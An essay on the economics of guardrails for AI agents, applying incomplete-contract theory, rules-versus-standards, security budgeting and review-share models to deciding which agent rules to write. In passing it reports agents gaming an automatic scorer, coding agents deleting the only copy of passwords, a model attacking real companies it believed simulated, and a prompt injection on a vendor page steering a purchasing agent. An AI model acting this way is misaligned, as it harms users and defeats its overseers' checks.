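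The chance of a failure is even harder to know beforehand. Testers would need 300,000 clean runs to show that a failure is rarer than 1 in 100,000, which is 15 times as many as the rule needs to pay for itself. Thinking about possible failures takes time too, and an engineer could easily spend $2,000 finding out whether a $2,000 rule is worthwhile. *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 2008) includes the effort of thinking in its model of how people write contracts, and argues that this effort leads them to rely on rough heuristics and leave gaps.

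A company can deal with rare situations by covering many of them at once. Suppose there are 500 different ways for the support agent to send records to the wrong person, each as likely and as costly as the first. Writing a separate rule for each would cost $1 million. For perhaps $10,000, the company could instead limit each email to records from the account registered to the recipient's address. This would save $50 per use and pay for itself after 200 uses, and nobody would have to list the 500 ways.

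### Conditional rules, rigid rules and discretion

Economists have studied a similar choice in contracts between people. They call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify the best action for every situation. Dye (1985), in *Costly Contract Contingencies*, models contracts in which each contingency costs something to include. Battigalli and Maggi (2002), in *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts*, distinguish two kinds of incompleteness that such costs can produce. A contract is rigid if it requires the same action in situations that call for different ones, and it leaves discretion if it doesn't specify the action in enough detail.

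Battigalli and Maggi's *Contracting over Time when Writing is Costly* (2000) gives the example of an airport supervisor who wants a guard to search a passenger's bag only if it is red. A conditional clause has to describe both the bag and the search, so it costs twice as much to write as the rigid clause "search the bag". Leaving the clause out costs nothing, but then the guard does as he likes. If nine bags in ten are red, the rigid clause gives the right result 90% of the time at half the writing cost.

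The same comparison applies to an agent. Suppose customers ask an airline's agent to change the name on a ticket. Nine requests in ten try to transfer the ticket to another person, which the airline forbids, and the rest correct a spelling mistake. Each wrong decision costs $10. Without a rule, the agent gets 30% of the requests wrong. A rigid ban on name changes costs $1,000 to write and wrongly blocks the spelling corrections, while a conditional rule costs $2,000 and leads to no wrong decisions.

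| Requests | No rule | Rigid ban | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $300 | $1,100 | $2,000 |
| 700 | $2,100 | $1,700 | $2,000 |
| 5,000 | $15,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |

The airline should leave the decision to the agent below 500 requests, ban name changes between 500 and 1,000, and write the conditional rule above 1,000.

In Battigalli and Maggi's model, a guard with discretion always does the opposite of what the supervisor wants. They chose this assumption for convenience, and it is too pessimistic for most language models. If a better model got only 5% of the name changes wrong, the rigid ban would never be worth writing, and the conditional rule would be worth writing only above 4,000 requests. As agents improve, fewer rules are worth writing against their ordinary mistakes. This doesn't hold for a rule against an attacker, who looks for the cases the agent gets wrong.

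### Writing the terms when the request arrives

People who deal with each other repeatedly can write one lasting contract with conditions, or they can wait to see what happens and write a short "spot contract" each time. Spot contracts don't have to cover situations that never arise, but the parties must keep paying to write new ones. Battigalli and Maggi find that the lasting contract is best if the relationship is likely to continue and the future is fairly uncertain.

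This result depends on how one counts the cost of writing. Twenty yes-or-no facts can combine into about a million situations. If each situation needs its own clause, as in Dye's model, a long-term contract soon becomes too expensive and spot contracts are the better choice. Battigalli and Maggi instead assign a cost to each sentence. If each fact matters to only one action, 20 conditional clauses cover every situation.

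A task-specific policy is much like a spot contract. Each one cost at most four cents in Cardei and colleagues' tests, so the $2,000 that pays for one fixed rule would pay for at least 50,000 of them. Language models have therefore made it much cheaper to wait for a request before writing a policy, although nobody checks most of the policies they write.

The timing of costs also affects how detailed a contract should be. In *Contractibility Design*, Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025) separate the cost of drafting a contract from the later cost of proving that someone broke it. In their model, even a small drafting cost makes it best to distinguish only a limited number of cases, while a large cost of proof does not. This is because the benefit of adding a case shrinks faster than the drafting cost as the cases get closer together. When the gap between two neighbouring cases is already small,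 halving it cuts the benefit of adding another case between them to about an eighth, but the drafting cost only to a quarter.

For a refund agent, this suggests setting a few limits, such as $50 for new customers and $200 for regular ones, rather than one for each customer. Corrao and colleagues also find that higher stakes don't necessarily justify more detail, which could explain why billion-dollar contracts contain phrases like "best efforts". Their model is about people who respond to payments and fines, so the comparison with AI agents is loose.

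### Can people contract without foreseeing events?

In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Maskin and Tirole argue that unforeseen events don't have to make contracts less efficient. In their view, two parties don't need to describe future events if they can estimate how likely they are to gain or lose various amounts. The parties can agree on the payoffs now and fill in the physical details later, provided that each has a reason to tell the truth then.

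*On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) describes a procedure that gives them such a reason. Suppose a company orders a machine before anyone knows what features it will have, and the price will depend on how much the finished machine is worth to the buyer.

1. The buyer states a value. The machine is worth $150 to him, but he claims $100 to get a lower price.
2. The seller, who also knows the true value, challenges the claim. The buyer must pay her a fine.
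3. The seller offers him a choice between buying the machine for $120 and not buying it. A buyer who valued it at $100 would walk away, but this buyer gains $30 by accepting, so his choice exposes the lie.
4. If he had told the truth and walked away, the seller would have had to pay twice the fine to an outsider.

The buyer expects a challenge only if he lies, so he states the true value without anyone having to describe the machine in advance.

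The result depends on strong assumptions. Both parties must be able to forecast their payoffs and must learn what happened. The best contract must also give the same payoffs in any two situations that differ only in ways that don't affect what the parties want. Many economic models meet this condition, but the standard model of an employer who judges a worker's effort by the firm's profit does not.

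The parties must also stick to the procedure. Just before the seller pays the outsider, both parties would gain by splitting the money instead, and the buyer might drop a valid challenge to get his share. Oliver Hart and John Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model meant to give incomplete contracts a rigorous basis. According to Maskin, their argument depends on parties who can't rule out renegotiation and who don't mind risk. If the parties dislike risk, he would replace the seller's payment with a large gamble against the buyer that has an average value of zero, which punishes the seller without rewarding the buyer.

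Maskin sets aside the cost of writing contracts, so the theorem is no argument against the $2,000 threshold. He also concedes that expecting people to forecast their payoffs may be unrealistic, and an agent's owner has the same difficulty with unforeseen failures. The procedure relies on fines, which have no obvious effect on a language model.

Specifying payoffs instead of events is still useful. The $200 daily cap on an agent's card does this, and it works because a bank can measure spending, but nobody has a similar way to measure leaked secrets.

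### Who decides when no rule applies

Someone has to decide what happens in situations a contract leaves out. *The costs and benefits of ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) divides contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything else. If listing every specific right costs too much, it may be best for one party to buy all the residual rights, and the paper defines ownership as this purchase. The other party loses those rights, which creates distortions. For example, a shopkeeper who rents her premises has less reason to improve them if the landlord can decide what happens to the improvements.

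Every guardrail also assigns residual rights, meaning the right to decide on actions the rules don't list. A blocklist gives that right to the agent, an approval prompt gives it to the user, and auto mode gives it to a second model. An allowlist refuses all unlisted actions. Choosing among these defaults takes far less work than writing rules for the unlisted actions, and the choice covers all of them.

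*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) summarises two results from this literature that bear on the choice. First, control should go to the party whose unspecified decisions matter more to the joint outcome. Second, formal authority, the right to decide, is distinct from real authority, the ability to decide in practice. A user who approves prompts out of habit has formal authority over the agent, but the agent has most of the real authority.

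### Rules and standards

Lawmakers can also leave part of a decision for later. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compares a law against driving faster than 55 miles per hour, which is a rule, with a law against driving at an excessive speed, which is a standard. Lawmakers have to work out the right speed before they can write the rule. With the standard, drivers and judges have to work it out each time. Rules therefore take more work to write but less to apply, which makes them better for situations that come up often. Standards are better for situations that come up rarely or vary a lot.

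Suppose a rule about refunds costs $2,000 more to write than the standard "refund customers when it is reasonable". If a clerk earning $60 an hour needs a minute to apply the standard, the rule becomes cheaper after 2,000 refunds. If a language model can apply the standard for one cent, the rule becomes cheaper only after 200,000.

Mistakes affect this result much more than the model's fee does. If the model misjudges one refund in 100 and each mistake costs $10, the standard costs 11 cents per refund with mistakes included, and the rule pays for itself after about 18,000 refunds. This assumes the rule causes no mistakes, but a rule for messy cases will cause some.

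LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, give a different reason to prefer standards. A system that maximises a reward under explicit constraints tends to end up at the edge of what they permit, as a company maximising its profit may do everything that is barely legal. A slightly wrong rule is therefore likely to lead to wrong behaviour. LaCroix and Bengio propose broad principles that human judges interpret.

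The proof that the best solution lies on the boundary covers only certain simple kinds of optimisation problem, and in others the best solution can lie elsewhere. A standard also has a boundary if a program applies it. An agent could learn to fool a model that judges whether its actions are reasonable, much as OpenAI's agents tried to fool an automatic scorer.

### A robot, some boxes and a vase

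Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the theory of incomplete contracts to AI by treating a system's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour in training, as a contract with its designer. Like people who draft contracts, designers leave gaps because they can't think of everything, decide that further detail isn't worth the effort, or expect to revise the terms once they know more. They also leave gaps because no known training method can express some of the things they want.

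In one example, a designer rewards a robot for carrying boxes across an empty room. Later, someone puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward includes no penalty for doing so. A human worker whose contract promised only a payment per box would still walk around it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to the institutions around the human contract. The worker knows she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or get a bad reputation, and she might also feel ashamed. Courts and social norms therefore add unwritten terms to her contract. The robot has only the written terms, so a contract that is good enough for a person may be dangerously incomplete for a machine.

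A fixed rule against breaking things wouldn't fully solve the problem. If the boxes held medical equipment that injured patients urgently needed, most people would want the robot to ignore the vase, unless perhaps the vase was sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to be able to predict what a community would condemn, as the worker does.

They were writing about systems that learn from rewards and have little other information. Current language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people behave, and most would probably avoid the vase. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) still treats the training of language models as incomplete contracting, because the meaning of an instruction such as "no harmful bias" depends on context. Training on text about norms also doesn't guarantee that a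 model will follow them, as the coding agents showed when they deleted the only copy of some passwords.

The analogy is weakest on enforcement. Courts deal with unforeseen events after they happen. In *Courts of Law and Unforeseen Contingencies*, for example, Anderlini, Felli and Postlewaite model a court that sees whether such an event has occurred and then decides whether the contract still stands. No ruling can restore a deleted database, and an agent has no wages or career to lose. A court can make the company that deployed the agent pay, as Air Canada had to. That deters the company rather than the agent, and gives the company more reason to write the missing rule.

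### Anthropic's choice between rules and judgment

Anthropic weighed rules against judgment when it wrote a constitution for its Claude models, a document about their values and behaviour that it published in January 2026 and uses in training. The company acknowledges there that clear rules make a model more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and are harder for users to argue around. But rules also fail to anticipate some situations and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly. Anthropic generally prefers to develop the model's judgment, and keeps firm rules for cases where mistakes would have severe consequences or where judgment might not be reliable enough.

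The constitution contains seven absolute prohibitions, including bans on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties and on helping to attack power grids. The threshold for writing a rule somewhat supports these exceptions. Very few requests concern such weapons, but the possible loss is enormous and the same rule applies to every conversation. Because none of the prohibitions requires the model to act, it can always obey all seven at once by refusing.

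Anthropic also describes a drawback of rules that the contract literature doesn't cover. If training makes a model recommend professional help whenever someone discusses their feelings, even when this doesn't help them, the model may learn that protecting itself matters more than the person it is talking to. Training on one narrow rule could then affect its behaviour in unrelated situations. This is a plausible reason to avoid such rules in training, but it doesn't apply to a check in ordinary code, which doesn't change the model's values.

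Only the model's own choice enforces the constitution, so it is not itself a guardrail. A written rule against attacking real companies might not have stopped Claude Mythos 5 in Anthropic's tests, because the model would have applied the rule while believing its targets were simulated. Blocking its internet access would have worked whatever the model believed.

### How much to spend in total

The threshold applies to one rule at a time. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb asked how much a company should spend in total on protecting information. In the cases they analysed, the best budget never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the loss the company would expect without any protection.

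If a company expects to lose $100,000 a year and can halve the remaining risk each time it spends a fixed amount, the best budget depends on that amount.

| Cost of halving the risk | Best budget | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $27,900 | $14,400 |
| $30,000 | $36,200 | $43,300 |
| $60,000 | $12,500 | $86,600 |
| $70,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

A modest budget removes most of the risk when protection is cheap, while the company soon does better to accept the loss when protection is expensive. The budget is largest between these two cases, but stays below $37,000.

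The proof is short. Let E be the expected loss without protection, z the best budget, and x the fraction of the loss that remains. At the best budget, the last dollar saves exactly one dollar, so it removes a share 1/(xE) of the remaining risk. If every earlier dollar removed at least as large a share, then:

```
ln(1/x) ≥ z/(xE),   so   z ≤ E × x ln(1/x)
```

The expression x ln(1/x) is never larger than 1/e, so z can't exceed about 37% of E.

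The limit therefore depends on the first dollars being at least as effective, in percentage terms, as the later ones. Gordon and Loeb proved the limit for two families of formulas with this property and left open whether it holds more widely. Jan Willemson (2006) showed that it doesn't by constructing a case in which the best budget was half of the expected loss. When he relaxed the conditions slightly, he could bring the best budget arbitrarily close to the entire expected loss.

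Rules for agents can easily violate the condition, because half a rule often gives no protection. If the company with the $2,000 email rule expects 25,000 uses, its expected loss is $2,500. The rule prevents all of that loss, so it is worth writing even though it costs 80% as much. The 37% limit is more plausible for a large budget spread over many rules, if the company writes the most valuable ones first.

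Gordon and Loeb also assume that the company cares only about its average loss and can estimate it. If its engineers overlook failures that account for half of that loss, the 37% limit they calculate will be half what it should be.

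## When guardrails cost more than they protect

A rule can be worth writing for an agent even if the agent isn't worth running. The threshold for writing a rule is based on comparing the agent with the rule to the agent without it. The owner also has to consider leaving the work to whoever does it now.

### No agent, an unguarded agent or a guarded one

Suppose a company is considering an agent for a batch of routine tasks. All the figures here are invented.

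| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of tasks | 10,000 |
| V | Value of a completed task over the next best method | $5 |
| p | Chance that a task causes harm without a guardrail | 1 in 2,000 |
| L | Loss when harm occurs | $20,000 |
| b | Share of tasks the guardrail wrongly blocks | 3% |
| r | Cost of running the guardrail, per task | $0.50 |
| e | Share of the expected harm that the guardrail averts | 0.9 |
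| F | Specification cost | $30,000 |

If a clerk does the task for $8 and the agent does it equally well for $3, V is $5. Because V is measured against the clerk, having no agent is worth exactly zero. The three choices are then worth:

```
no agent:          0
unguarded agent:   N(V − pL)
guarded agent:     N[(1 − b)V − r − (1 − e)pL] − F
```

With the guardrail, the company loses V on every wrongly blocked task, pays r on all tasks, bears the harm that the guardrail fails to avert, and pays F once. Subtracting the unguarded agent's value from the guarded agent's shows that the guardrail beats its absence when:

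```
N(epL − bV − r) > F
```

On each task, the guardrail prevents harm worth epL but costs bV in blocked work and r to run. To break even, the difference, added up over all the tasks, must at least equal F.

In the example, the expected harm per task is $10, twice what the task earns, so the unguarded agent loses $50,000 over 10,000 tasks. The guarded agent earns $4.85 per task after wrongful blocks. Subtracting 50 cents for running the guardrail and $1 for the remaining harm leaves $3.35 per task, or $33,500 in total. After the specification cost, the company gains $3,500.

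If there are only 5,000 tasks, the agent loses $25,000 without the guardrail and $13,250 with it. The guardrail is worth its price, since it saves $8.35 per task and repays its cost after about 3,600 tasks. But the company loses money either way, so it should not deploy the agent at all. A manager who asked only whether the guardrail was worth its price would miss this.

Suppose there are 10,000 tasks again, but each harm costs only $2,000. The unguarded agent gains $40,000 and the guarded one $12,500. The guardrail averts 90 cents of harm per task and costs 65 cents, a net saving of 25 cents, so it would need 120,000 tasks to repay its specification cost.

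Someone who says that an agent is too costly to guard could mean that the company should drop the guardrail or that it should drop the agent. The right choice depends mostly on how much harm the agent could do without the guardrail.

| Number of tasks | Unguarded agent is best if L is | Guarded agent is best if L is | No agent is best if L is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | below $10,000 | never | above $10,000 |
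| 10,000 | below about $8,100 | about $8,100 to $27,000 | above $27,000 |
| 100,000 | below about $2,100 | about $2,100 to $81,000 | above $81,000 |

This guardrail is never the best choice for an agent that handles fewer than about 7,800 tasks. If the harm is small, the guardrail isn't worth its cost, and if the harm is large, the agent is unprofitable even with the guardrail.

That result applies to one guardrail, and a cheaper one may give a different result. If the company with 5,000 tasks could cap the agent's spending for $2,000, with no running cost, it would gain $7,250 even if the cap averted only 70% of the harm and wrongly blocked 3% of tasks. It is worth checking whether a cruder limit would be enough before giving up on an agent.

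*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) gives some evidence that crude limits can help. In its experiments, agents ordered stock along a supply chain, and an agent that ran out would sometimes order far too much, which passed exaggerated demand on to its suppliers. The researchers gave each agent a fixed budget that its orders could not exceed. Total costs fell by 25% with GPT-5 mini, 39% with GPT-4o mini and 41% with Llama 4 Maverick. A budget takes almost no work to specify, and here it improved the agents' results. These models are fairly weak by current standards, and agents that over-order less would gain less from the limit.

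### Small errors in the estimates

The $3,500 gain depends on figures the company can't know precisely. If the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 2,000, the guarded agent loses $6,500. It loses the same amount if the guardrail averts 80% of the harm instead of 90%, because either change doubles the remaining harm to $2 per task.

Testing can narrow the range, but by the 3/n rule it would take at least 6,000 runs without a failure. For a small deployment, those runs could cost more than the agent would ever earn.

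The formula also leaves out some costs. A wrongly blocked task may cost more than V if someone has to work out what went wrong before passing it to the clerk. The value of e holds only if people leave the guardrail on.

Refusing to deploy an agent can also be a mistake. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), which studies the economics of coding agents, calls it under-delegation when an expensive engineer does repetitive, easily checked work that an agent could do safely. Over-delegation is letting an agent use computing time and reviewers' attention on work that is hard to verify or could do widespread damage. Under-delegation is probably harder to notice, because people don't file incident reports when an engineer spends time on work an agent could have done.

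### Sharing the specification cost

F is a one-time cost, so it adds less to the cost of each task as the number of tasks grows. In the example, it adds $3 per task over 10,000 tasks and 30 cents per task over 100,000.

A company can get the same effect by using one guardrail for many agents. Suppose it has ten similar agents with 5,000 tasks each, and $25,000 of the $30,000 goes on work they can share, such as code that checks customers' identities, and the other $5,000 on rules specific to each agent. Splitting the shared work ten ways reduces the cost to $7,500 per agent, so the company gains $9,250 on each agent instead of losing $13,250.

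A very large number of agents could eventually share this work. Exame's *40% das empresas podem desativar agentes de IA até 2027* (2026) reports a forecast by the business research firm Gartner that an average Fortune 500 company could have more than 150,000 agents in use by 2028. Few of them would justify a $30,000 guardrail of their own.

But sharing works only to the extent that the agents are similar. In a press release on governing agents, Gartner (2026) argues that applying the same controls to every agent restricts simple agents too much and autonomous ones too little. In the formula, F per task falls, but b rises for the simple agents and e falls for the autonomous ones. Gartner adds that overly tight controls lead staff to build their own agents outside the official system, where presumably none of the company's guardrails apply.

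Gartner recommends matching controls to an agent's level of autonomy. It describes four levels: agents that only read data, agents that give advice for a person to carry out, agents that act after a person approves each action, and agents that act alone within limits. It suggests access limits, logging and basic tests for agents that only read, and continuous monitoring and fast rollback for those that act alone. This seems sensible, though Gartner offers no measurements of what each level costs.

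Sharing also doesn't reduce r. If a person had to spend nine minutes checking each task at $60 an hour, r would be $9, and a $5 task would be unprofitable no matter how many tasks there were. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, notes that the cost of human oversight in general can undermine the main reason for using an agent, which is that it works without supervision.

### What share of actions to review

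A company doesn't have to review everything or nothing. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a simple model of how much to review. Let a be the share of actions that the agent takes without review, c the cost of reviewing one action, and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action. The average cost per action is:

```
T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)
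```

The number β measures how much unreviewed errors spread through other unreviewed actions. In the book's invented example, a purchasing agent follows an instruction on a vendor's web page to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent places forty overpriced orders before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page might have placed only one.

To find the best share, differentiate T and set the result to zero:

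```
−c + h + 2βha = 0,   so   a* = (c − h) / (2βh)
```

If h is at least c, a* is zero or negative, so the company should review every action. If h is less than c/(1 + 2β), a* is above 1, so it should review none. If h is between these limits, it should review some.

If a review costs $3, the expected harm is $1 and β is 1.5, then a* is 2/3 and the company should review one action in three. The book gives 0.78 for an agent whose harm is "a third" of the review cost, but that figure matches h = 0.3c, and exactly a third gives 0.67.

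At this optimum, the average cost is $2.33 per action, compared with $2.50 for reviewing nothing and $3 for reviewing everything. Finding the right share saves only 17 cents per action over having no review. The choice matters far more when the expected harm is higher. If it is $2.40, the optimal share in the model is about 92%, and the average cost is $2.98, compared with $6 for reviewing nothing.

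A company may not be free to choose the optimum. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that the law may require a person to be involved in some decisions whatever the cost, and that the company may not have enough reviewers. If the company in the $2.40 case had staff to review only a fifth of the actions, its average cost would rise to $4.82, and it might do better to give the agent less work.

The model can't show when having no agent would be better, because it leaves out the value of the actions. If each action in the $1 case earned only $2, the agent would lose 33 cents per action even with the best share of actions reviewed.

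It also assumes that a reviewer catches every error. In Anthropic's study, hired testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers caught that share of the harm and errors didn't spread, a $3 review would be worth doing only if the expected harm exceeded about $22. These numbers only illustrate how the model works, and Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated its parameters for a real agent.

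### Choosing which actions to review

The review-share model treats all actions as equally risky, so a reviewer might as well pick them at random. Real reviewers can usually choose better than that. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) gives a formula for the cost of a whole case in which the agent decides some steps and passes others to a person. The formula gives each kind of decision its own cost and adds a penalty for each error the agent makes.

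If passing a step to a person doesn't change later steps, the formula implies that the agent should do so when its chance of error times the penalty exceeds the extra cost of the person's decision. If a person costs $4 more than the agent and an error costs $100, people should handle the steps on which the agent is wrong more than 4% of the time. This assumes that people make no errors, as in the review-share model.

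*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) suggests that simple clues can help with this choice. It examines 33,707 sets of code changes that agents submitted to software projects. Projects accepted 28.3% of them at once, but others led to long exchanges, some of which the agent abandoned. Using features such as file types and the size of the change, a model identified a fifth of the submissions that included 69% of those needing the most effort. The model doesn't predict how much harm a submission would do, though, and even a one-line change can take down a service.

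### When the person who checks doesn't bear the loss

In many companies, a worker decides whether to check an agent's output, and the employer bears most of the loss if the output is wrong. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task themselves, delegate it to an AI system without checking the result, or delegate it, check the result, and redo the task if they find an error.

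Their default settings, read as dollars, show where the thresholds come from. Success is worth $8 to the worker and failure costs her $6, a difference of $14. She succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%, so handing over a task unchecked costs her 10% of $14, or $1.40, on average, but saves her the effort of doing it.

A worker who can't check well should do every task by hand if her effort costs less than $1.40, and otherwise delegate every task without checking. An increase from $1.39 to $1.41 is therefore enough to switch her from doing all the work herself to delegating all of it.

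The employer has more at stake, since the difference between success and failure is worth $26 to it. Unchecked delegation costs it $2.60 per task and saves it only about 42 cents, its 30% share of the cost of the effort the worker avoids, for a net loss of about $2.18. The worker's choice is sensible for her and doesn't imply that she is lazy or has misjudged the AI.

Checking is worthwhile for workers who are good at it. The AI fails at 35% of tasks, and redoing a failed task is worth 75% of $14, or $10.50, minus the cost of the worker's effort. If redoing a task costs a worker $1.40 in effort, perfect checking would be worth about $3.19 per task, before counting the time spent checking. A skilled checker can get much of that value quickly, while an unskilled checker's effort would cost more than the errors she found were worth.

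A better AI can make the employer worse off. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, the threshold falls to 70 cents, so a worker whose effort costs $1 and who can't check stops doing the task by hand. The employer loses $1.30 through extra failures and saves 30 cents, a net loss of $1 per task that it did not have with the weaker AI. This problem disappears once the AI succeeds more often than the worker.

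An employer can respond by giving workers a larger share of the benefit from success or, if it can observe whether they check, by paying them for checking. In the model, paying for checks leads more workers to do them. In practice, it might only lead them to click "approve" more often, since clicks are easier to observe than attention.

The abrupt switches depend partly on the convenient assumption that each additional delegated task is worth the same to the worker. When Huang and colleagues make delegation more burdensome as its share rises, some workers delegate only part of their work and the switches are less abrupt, but the conflict between worker and employer remains.

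Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to data on clinicians reading chest X-rays. One clinician correctly diagnosed 44.7% of 38 cases alone and 39.5% with the AI's help, but spent about a third less time per case with it. This matches the pattern the model describes, but the difference in accuracy is only two cases. They present the exercise as a way to estimate the model's parameters, not as a test of the model.

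### Checking as the scarce cost

If agents keep getting cheaper and people don't get faster at checking their work, checking will make up a growing share of the cost of each task. Suppose checking a task takes $4 worth of a person's time. If the agent costs $10 per task, checking is 29% of the total. If the agent costs $1, checking is 80%, and at 10 cents it is 98%. Any further cut in the agent's price could then save at most 10 cents of the $4.10 total.

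*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a model of the whole economy on this idea. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system able to do most kinds of intellectual work.) The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking the work depends on three things: the checker's wage, the checker's experience, and how long it takes to learn whether the work was right. A programmer finds out within moments whether code runs, while an investor may wait years to learn whether an investment was sound.

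Experienced people check work faster but are paid more. If a senior engineer takes half as long as a junior one and earns three times as much, the senior engineer's check costs 50% more. Catalini and colleagues also worry about the supply of experienced checkers, because workers learn to check by first doing routine work, which agents are taking over.

In this model, agents can productively do a task only if automating it costs less than paying a person and checking it costs less than a budget B, the most anyone would pay to be sure of the result. The verifiable share is the share of tasks that meet both conditions. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check fall into the "Runaway Risk Zone".

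Firms have a reason to deploy agents in that zone anyway, because the savings appear immediately, while errors may take years to be discovered and some of the losses fall on other people. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray quotes Catalini comparing unchecked work to technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that someone has to fix later.

Work that is expensive to check is a problem only when the expected harm is also large. Catalini and colleagues go too far when they assume in their model that unchecked work uses up resources and creates risk without adding to output. In the example where each harm cost $2,000, the unguarded agent gained $40,000, and leaving it unguarded was the right decision even if the company bore every loss.

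It also matters whether a person has to do the checking. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI gives false confidence, because both may have the same blind spots. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues nearly the opposite for software. It cites a figure that developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on code review. It argues that as automated reviewers improve, they leave fewer errors for people to find, but people's time costs as much as before. The paper claims that human review is already no longer worth its cost, but it bases this on an argument about trends and does not measure what human reviewers still catch.

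The study of Claude Code's permission prompts gives each side some support, since the classifier did far better than the human testers but both tended to miss the same commands. For ordinary errors, AI checking will probably keep r much lower than Catalini and colleagues suppose. It is less likely to do so when the checker must judge what the user wanted, or when an agent is trying to deceive it.

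These models and the three-way comparison are ways to reason about costs, but they don't estimate them. None shows how many tasks agents in an actual company should do or how much checking they need.

### What checking costs in practice

*AgentGuard*, an automated guardrail, reduced a coding agent's abnormal runs by 61.4% for an extra 0.4 cents per run. If 1 run in 100 would otherwise be abnormal, the guardrail pays for itself if an abnormal run costs more than about 65 cents, not counting development costs. However, the agent could ignore the guardrail, because it works by adding instructions to the agent's context.

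Human review costs more, and it is often missing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examines 33,596 sets of changes that agents submitted to popular software projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by other agents, and 16% had at least one human reviewer. Maintainers may have looked at some of the others without leaving a comment, so the true share with human review is probably higher.

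Reviewing AI-written code seems to take people longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The increase per review is modest, but agents can submit far more code than people can. The number of rounds doesn't show whether the extra ones caught anything serious.

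ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports a survey finding that 84% of AI engineering teams spend at least half their time on safety infrastructure. The survey was done for Sinch, a company that sells customer communications services. Sinch calls this a "guardrail tax" and says that communications providers like itself should supply much of that infrastructure, so it has an interest in making the problem look large. The figure is executives' impression of how teams spend their time, and it doesn't show how much harm the work prevented.

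Still, Sinch may be right that suppliers could do some of this work more cheaply, because they can spread F over many customers. But a supplier can't know each customer's refund policy, so the company that uses the agent will still bear part of the cost.

### Cancelled and demoted agents

Many companies have withdrawn agents after deploying them, but it is hard to say how many. IT Brew's *AI customer communications agents have a governance problem* reports on a January survey of 2,527 executives in six industries, in which 74% said their company had rolled back or shut down a customer communications agent because of a governance failure. The main reasons were exposure of customer data (31%), false statements by the agent or damage to the brand (22%) and the lack of a usable record of what the agent had done (16%).

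A company counts towards the 74% even if it withdrew only one agent out of fifty, or paused one and later restored it. Few of these companies can have given up on agents altogether, since 98% of respondents planned to increase their spending on AI.

The share with a rollback was higher, at 81%, among companies that described their guardrails as fully mature. Sinch attributes this to better monitoring, which lets these companies notice more failures. That is plausible, but companies with more agents, or agents in riskier jobs, would also have more guardrails and more rollbacks. The survey doesn't show that guardrails cause failures or that they fail to prevent them.

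The Tribune's *Companies pull back on AI as weak workplace collaboration hurts results* reports that a survey by another vendor, CambrianEdge.ai, found that 18% of organisations had rolled back or abandoned AI initiatives. The survey covered 775 professionals in 104 organisations and asked about AI of every kind. Both vendors sell something meant to prevent the failures they report, and the gap between 18% and 74% shows how much the results depend on the question and on who answers it.

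Two widely repeated figures from Gartner are forecasts, though people sometimes quote them as results. Exame's *Custo, risco e falta de controle* (2026) reports that in June 2025 Gartner predicted companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. In May 2026, Gartner predicted that by 2027, 40% of enterprises would demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps they found only after an incident. The later forecast counts enterprises, so it could come true even if companies withdrew only a tiny fraction of their agents.

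ITPro's *The AI rollback nobody wants to talk about* (2026) explains why costs may appear late. A small team can supervise a trial by hand and tolerate minor flaws, but a wider deployment needs stricter security rules, compliance checks and connections to other systems. In the formula, V can look high during a trial while F and r are still close to zero.

Companies also seem to be growing more cautious about removing human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on VentureBeat's surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. In July, 75% of respondents let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. A fall that large in one month could partly reflect who answered, and the figures combine current practice with plans.

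Reducing an agent's role is often better than shutting it down. Exame describes companies that turn an agent into an assistant, which suggests actions and leaves the decision to a person, or restrict it to a narrow job such as sorting internal support requests. In the example with 5,000 tasks, where both the guarded and the unguarded agent lost money, an assistant that saved $1 of the clerk's time per task without causing harm would gain the company $5,000. But the clerk would have to read its suggestions properly, or the company would in effect be running an unguarded agent again.

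A company deciding whether to withdraw an agent should ignore what it has already spent on guardrails. Suppose the company expected 10,000 tasks, paid the $30,000, and then learned that there would be only 5,000. Completing those tasks would leave it with a loss of $13,250, but stopping before the first would lose the full $30,000. As long as the guarded agent earns $3.35 per task, the company should keep using it.

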